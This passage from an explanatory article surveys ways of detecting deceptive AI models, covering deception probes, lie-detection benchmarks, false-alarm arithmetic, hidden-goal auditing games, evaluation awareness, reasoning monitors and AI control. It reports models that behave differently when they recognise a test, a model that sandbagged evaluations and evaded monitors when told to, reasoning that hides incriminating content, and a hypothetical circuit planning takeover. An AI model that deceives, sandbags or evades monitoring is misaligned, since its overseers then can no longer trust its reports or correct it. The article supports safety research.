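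Contract work may be more useful for finding and fixing faults, since the people who can change the training get the results, but it makes Goodfire a weaker independent check. If OpenAI adjusts a training run until Goodfire's tools stop finding a problem, the tools have influenced the training even though no probe served as a reward, and their failure to find the problem is weaker evidence that it is gone. The agreement with Apollo Research partly addresses this weakness. Apollo's team is to assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

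## What partial understanding can detect and what it cannot rule out

Developers can sometimes tell that a model is lying without knowing how it works, because all they need is a sign that appears more often with lies than with honest answers. Researchers have looked for such signs in models' activations, written reasoning and behaviour in tests. Finding a sign is evidence that the model is lying, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is honest.

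### Training and reading a probe

The cheapest internal check is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common recipe for detecting deception. Researchers give a model the start of a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the", under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the statement. They leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the sentence turns out to be true. Then they fit weights w and a constant b that best separate the two sets of activations h:

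score = w·h + b

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose there are only two activations per token, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. Three tokens of a new answer with activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) then have scores of 0, 2 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 50, 88 and 98 per cent. Their average score of 2 raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold. Researchers often set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary answers and choosing a score that only 1 per cent of them exceed.

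Running such a probe takes a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself, so a company can use one in every conversation. Google already uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They found that existing designs performed poorly on long inputs. New designs fixed this, but probes also needed more varied training data to work across many kinds of input.

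A probe relies on a correlation, so the direction it finds need not be the one that drives the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the fitting method that detected deception best did not produce the best steering vector. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

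### The same denial, true and false

To test a probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks such examples. A model that makes a false statement may be mistaken rather than lying.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI avoid part of this problem by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and half of the transcripts contain such a statement. In most cases the transcript itself shows whether it contains one. For example, the assistant gives a plainly wrong answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes. The team estimates that 0.74 per cent of the transcripts are labelled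 incorrectly.

Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers of the model. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels whatever the rest of the conversation contributes to both scores.

In the most demanding test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it and was therefore lying. Nobody could have identified the lie by reading the text. With thresholds set on familiar data, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. A different team had found probes ineffective in this setting earlier in 2026, and this result shows that the failure did not reflect a permanent limit.

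The probes also worked on AI agents instructed to pursue a secret side task while doing ordinary work. They reached an AUROC of 0.987 on 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In a second test with longer tasks, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. For those tasks, however, the researchers asked directly about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms. An investigator who does not know what misbehaviour to expect cannot choose the question as well.

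### Lies unlike those in the training data

Other probes have done much worse on unfamiliar lies. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of data, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The standard probe, trained only on honest and deceptive instructions, averaged 0.689. On a set of lies told under pressure, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Choosing the best of many specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but a developer would have to know the type of deception in advance to do this.

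Many training sets for lie-detecting probes consist of lies that a model told on instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with spontaneous lies, which Llama-3.1-70B told when it had an incentive but no instruction to lie. A probe trained on instructed lies made no mistakes on other instructed lies, but its accuracy fell to 89 per cent on spontaneous ones. A probe trained on spontaneous lies transferred better, reaching 98 per cent accuracy on instructed ones. This suggests that developers should train probes on spontaneous lies, the harder case, although the evidence comes from one model and machine-written scenarios.

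Lie detectors can fail when a model lies about what it knows. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that they know them. One standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies in a Llama model, meaning that it rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 88 per cent of the time. The researchers also built detectors from the difference between deceptive and honest role-play, but these responded mainly to the words of a denial. When a lie and an honest reply were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", the main versions of these detectors did no better than random directions on two of the four models.

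They then tried a more specific signal. They gave models questions with known answers and questions that nobody could answer, followed each with the same denial, and took the difference in activations between the two sets. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. None of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies across the benchmark on any model when they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of each dataset's honest answers.

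These detectors are simpler than the ones from FAR.AI, so the results do not show that larger probes would fail too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) traces much of the fragility to narrow training data. Training on more writing styles largely fixed the failures caused by changes in style. More variety helps with the kinds of lie that developers think to include, but they can't tell from a good average score whether the next kind will resemble those.

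### One deception in ten thousand conversations

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in 100 out of a million conversations. At the rates Hollinsworth and colleagues measured for hidden-goal denials, the probe would catch 94 of the 100, but it would also flag 3 per cent of the 999,900 honest conversations, or 29,997. About one alarm in 320 would be real, and at five minutes per alarm a team would need about 2,500 hours to check them all.

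A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but can lose too many real cases. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested a probe on agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and compared the agents' reports with what they had actually done. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with false reports at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Applying all three pairs of rates to the same million conversations gives:

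| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 94 | 6 | 29,997 | 1 in 320 |
| 56.8% | 2% | 57 | 43 | 19,998 | 1 in 350 |
| 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 81 | 9,999 | 1 in 530 |

A probe that catches 94 per cent of deceptive conversations would have to wrongly flag only about one honest conversation in 10,600 for half its alarms to be real.

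A second check that uses more computation can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. Kramár and colleagues found that combining probes with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy with little computation. Suppose such a monitor reads the 30,091 conversations in the table's first row, correctly flags 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That would leave 85 real cases and 300 false alarms, so more than one in five of the remaining alarms would be real. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Probes often flag fiction and role-play, and a text monitor might too, which would leave more false alarms.

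A low hit rate matters less when the developer is looking for repeated deception than for a single irreversible act. If a model deceives 100 users, even a probe with a hit rate of 18.9 per cent has less than a one in a billion chance of missing every case, provided each miss is independent of the others. Someone who checks the alarms would then discover that the model has a problem. But if the probe cannot detect that particular kind of lie, it will miss all 100. And if the model acts only once, in a way that nobody can undo, the developer has only one chance to catch it.

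### Searching for a planted goal

Auditors must know what they are looking for to use a probe, but they may first have to discover what is wrong. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether researchers could do this in an auditing game, which Neel Nanda described in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams of researchers to find it. Only some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder.

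Most of the teams eventually found the goal, and a team with the sparse autoencoder won. Nanda considers this one of the best demonstrations that interpretability can be useful for safety, because the teams had to find a real fact about the model rather than just give a plausible explanation.

A win by one fast researcher is limited evidence for the tool, because that person's skill or luck could also explain it. The teams also knew there was a goal to find, so their success gives little guidance on when to stop a search that finds nothing. Later evidence is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in which access to a model's internals did not improve an automated auditor's results.

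Planted goals may also make it too easy to get the truth by questioning a model. A commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) points out that researchers do little to polish how such models talk about themselves. Companies train their products much harder to sound friendly. If that training changes a model's answers more than its internal representations, looking inside would have a larger advantage over questioning with commercial models than it does in the games.

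### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests have a related weakness. Nanda says that models are already good at detecting when they are being tested, and that they sometimes act differently when they do. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't establish that a model would behave well outside it.

Internal evidence can help here. In its work on evaluation awareness, Anthropic used activation steering to alter Claude Sonnet's representation of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 out of 100 test conversations, but in 8 out of 100 when researchers suppress the direction that represents being tested (the numbers are invented). The original result would then have made the model look safer than it is.

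This comparison needs a control, because pushing activations in any direction can change what a model does. In Luikham's experiments, steering against a deception direction turned 97 per cent of the model's fabricated answers into honest ones, but steering along random directions with the same strength did so in 35 per cent of cases. If the behaviour does not change, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have removed only part of the recognition.

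### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a second model can read those steps for signs of bad intent. This needs no access to activations and no trained probe. Nanda expects it to work best on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, because the model probably needs to write down important steps to complete them. But written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and if developers penalise a model for revealing thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them.

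OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

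OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. But to the extent that the flags depend on written reasoning, a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour would receive fewer of them even if it misbehaved just as often. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

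Astra's architecture may make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written token and the next. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until no human could follow the models' reasoning. Probes do not depend on written reasoning, and the FAR.AI team tested theirs without it for this reason. A probe and a monitor that reads the written reasoning may therefore each catch what the other misses.

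### The argument from the unexplained remainder

All these methods can provide evidence that a model does something. A claim that it never does something is different, because it covers every input the model could receive and every mechanism that could produce the behaviour. Suppose researchers have explained part of what determines the score for a forbidden action:

score(x) = explained part(x) + remainder(x)

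Their explanation may be right for every input x. The claim still depends on what the remainder does for inputs that nobody has tried.

Studying the parts one at a time doesn't solve this, as Nanda's example of the harmless-looking neurons for pointed objects and socks, reported by Hindustan Times, illustrates. Let p be 1 when the pointed-object neuron fires and s be 1 when the sock neuron does, with both otherwise 0, and let a third neuron compute

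t = max(0, p + s − 1.5)

Suppose neuron p fires on pointed objects, neuron s fires on socks, and a third neuron, t, takes input from both. If only one of p and s fires, t is 0. If both fire, t is 0.5, and later layers can use it to start a plan to take over the world. The labels "pointed objects" and "socks" would be correct, but nobody could infer the plan from them. If p and s each fire on one token in 1,000, independently, they fire together on about one token in a million, so a short test would probably never reveal the plan. The 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three.

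A researcher who studied t itself might notice the danger, so labelling neurons can help. But t could be among the 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles in that model that Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, does not yet understand. The harmful combination could also act through many small effects instead of a single neuron.

Understanding a high percentage of a model therefore doesn't rule out deception. When Rob Wiblin suggested in an interview with Nanda that deception could be in the 10 per cent of a model that nobody understands, or in the last 1 per cent, Nanda agreed. The part that nobody understands is also unlikely to be a random sample of the model. If simple descriptions lose unusual cases first, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, that part will tend to contain those cases.

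### Making the remainder matter less

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested using only the part of a model that people understand. If researchers could explain 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run the explanation in place of the model and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Others objected that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. They added that a replacement built from autoencoder features can carry over behaviour that the feature labels don't describe. The replacement would also be weaker, since even a small increase in loss is equivalent to undoing a large amount of training.

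Researchers can also prove a limit on the remainder's effect without explaining it. If the explained part keeps a forbidden action at least 3 points below a permitted one, and the remainder can never close the gap by more than 2, the model will never prefer the forbidden action. Such a limit is easy to calculate for a single unexplained vector of weights. If its length is 0.5 and the activations it multiplies never exceed a length of 4, it can add at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. But if ten layers each have an unexplained part of that size, a worst-case calculation must allow for 20 points, even if the real total is never more than 1. Compact proofs run into this difficulty in networks far smaller than a language model.

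A developer can also set the limit outside the model. An agent with no means of sending money cannot empty a bank account, whatever its network computes. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are working against their developers, relies mostly on such restrictions. They protect against mechanisms that nobody has found, but the software that enforces them must be secure, and an agent with few permissions is less useful.

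Combining several checks also helps if they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss 20 per cent of cases would together miss 0.8 per cent if their failures were independent. If all three fail on the same 10 per cent of cases and each independently misses 20 per cent of the rest, they together miss almost 11 per cent. Nanda therefore values interpretability as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of behavioural tests. For the same reason, a third probe trained on the same data would add little.

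Nanda argues more broadly that nobody should expect a guarantee from any method. He compares such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you. Engineers also accept small risks of failure in bridges and aircraft, and they can estimate some of these risks statistically. If a million representative tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. That would still allow about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. More importantly, the calculation requires the tests to resemble real use, and a model, unlike a bridge, may behave differently if it recognises a test. The comparison with engineering justifies accepting some risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

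### What each side would accept as success

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants interpretability to become reliable before models become very powerful. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he notes that developers can find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, only by trial and error. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also says that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, because developers can't fully set limits on its behaviour. To meet this standard, developers would have to be able to make firm claims about what a model will and will not do by inspecting its internals. This is hard because blocking every jailbreak requires showing that none remain.

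Nanda suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. He used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to it, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide it for systems far more intelligent than people, though he holds this view tentatively because large numbers of AI systems doing research might find methods that people have not. He would count interpretability as a success if it became one useful safeguard among several, for example by helping auditors find hidden goals faster or by making deception riskier for a model. This aim is easier to test than Amodei's, since researchers can compare results with and without a tool, but developers would still have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

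Some critics would give interpretability a smaller role. One commenter on Nanda's post doubts that internal evidence alone would persuade other people that a model is deceptive, and points out that detecting a scheming model does not make it safe to use. Such critics would rather show that a model cannot cause serious harm within its restrictions even if it tries. But Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust to models that only appear to share their developers' aims. Control research partly avoids this problem by assuming the worst about a model's intentions, but its tests still have to draw out the most damaging things the model can do. A model that hides its abilities could pass these tests, and internal evidence might help to expose that.
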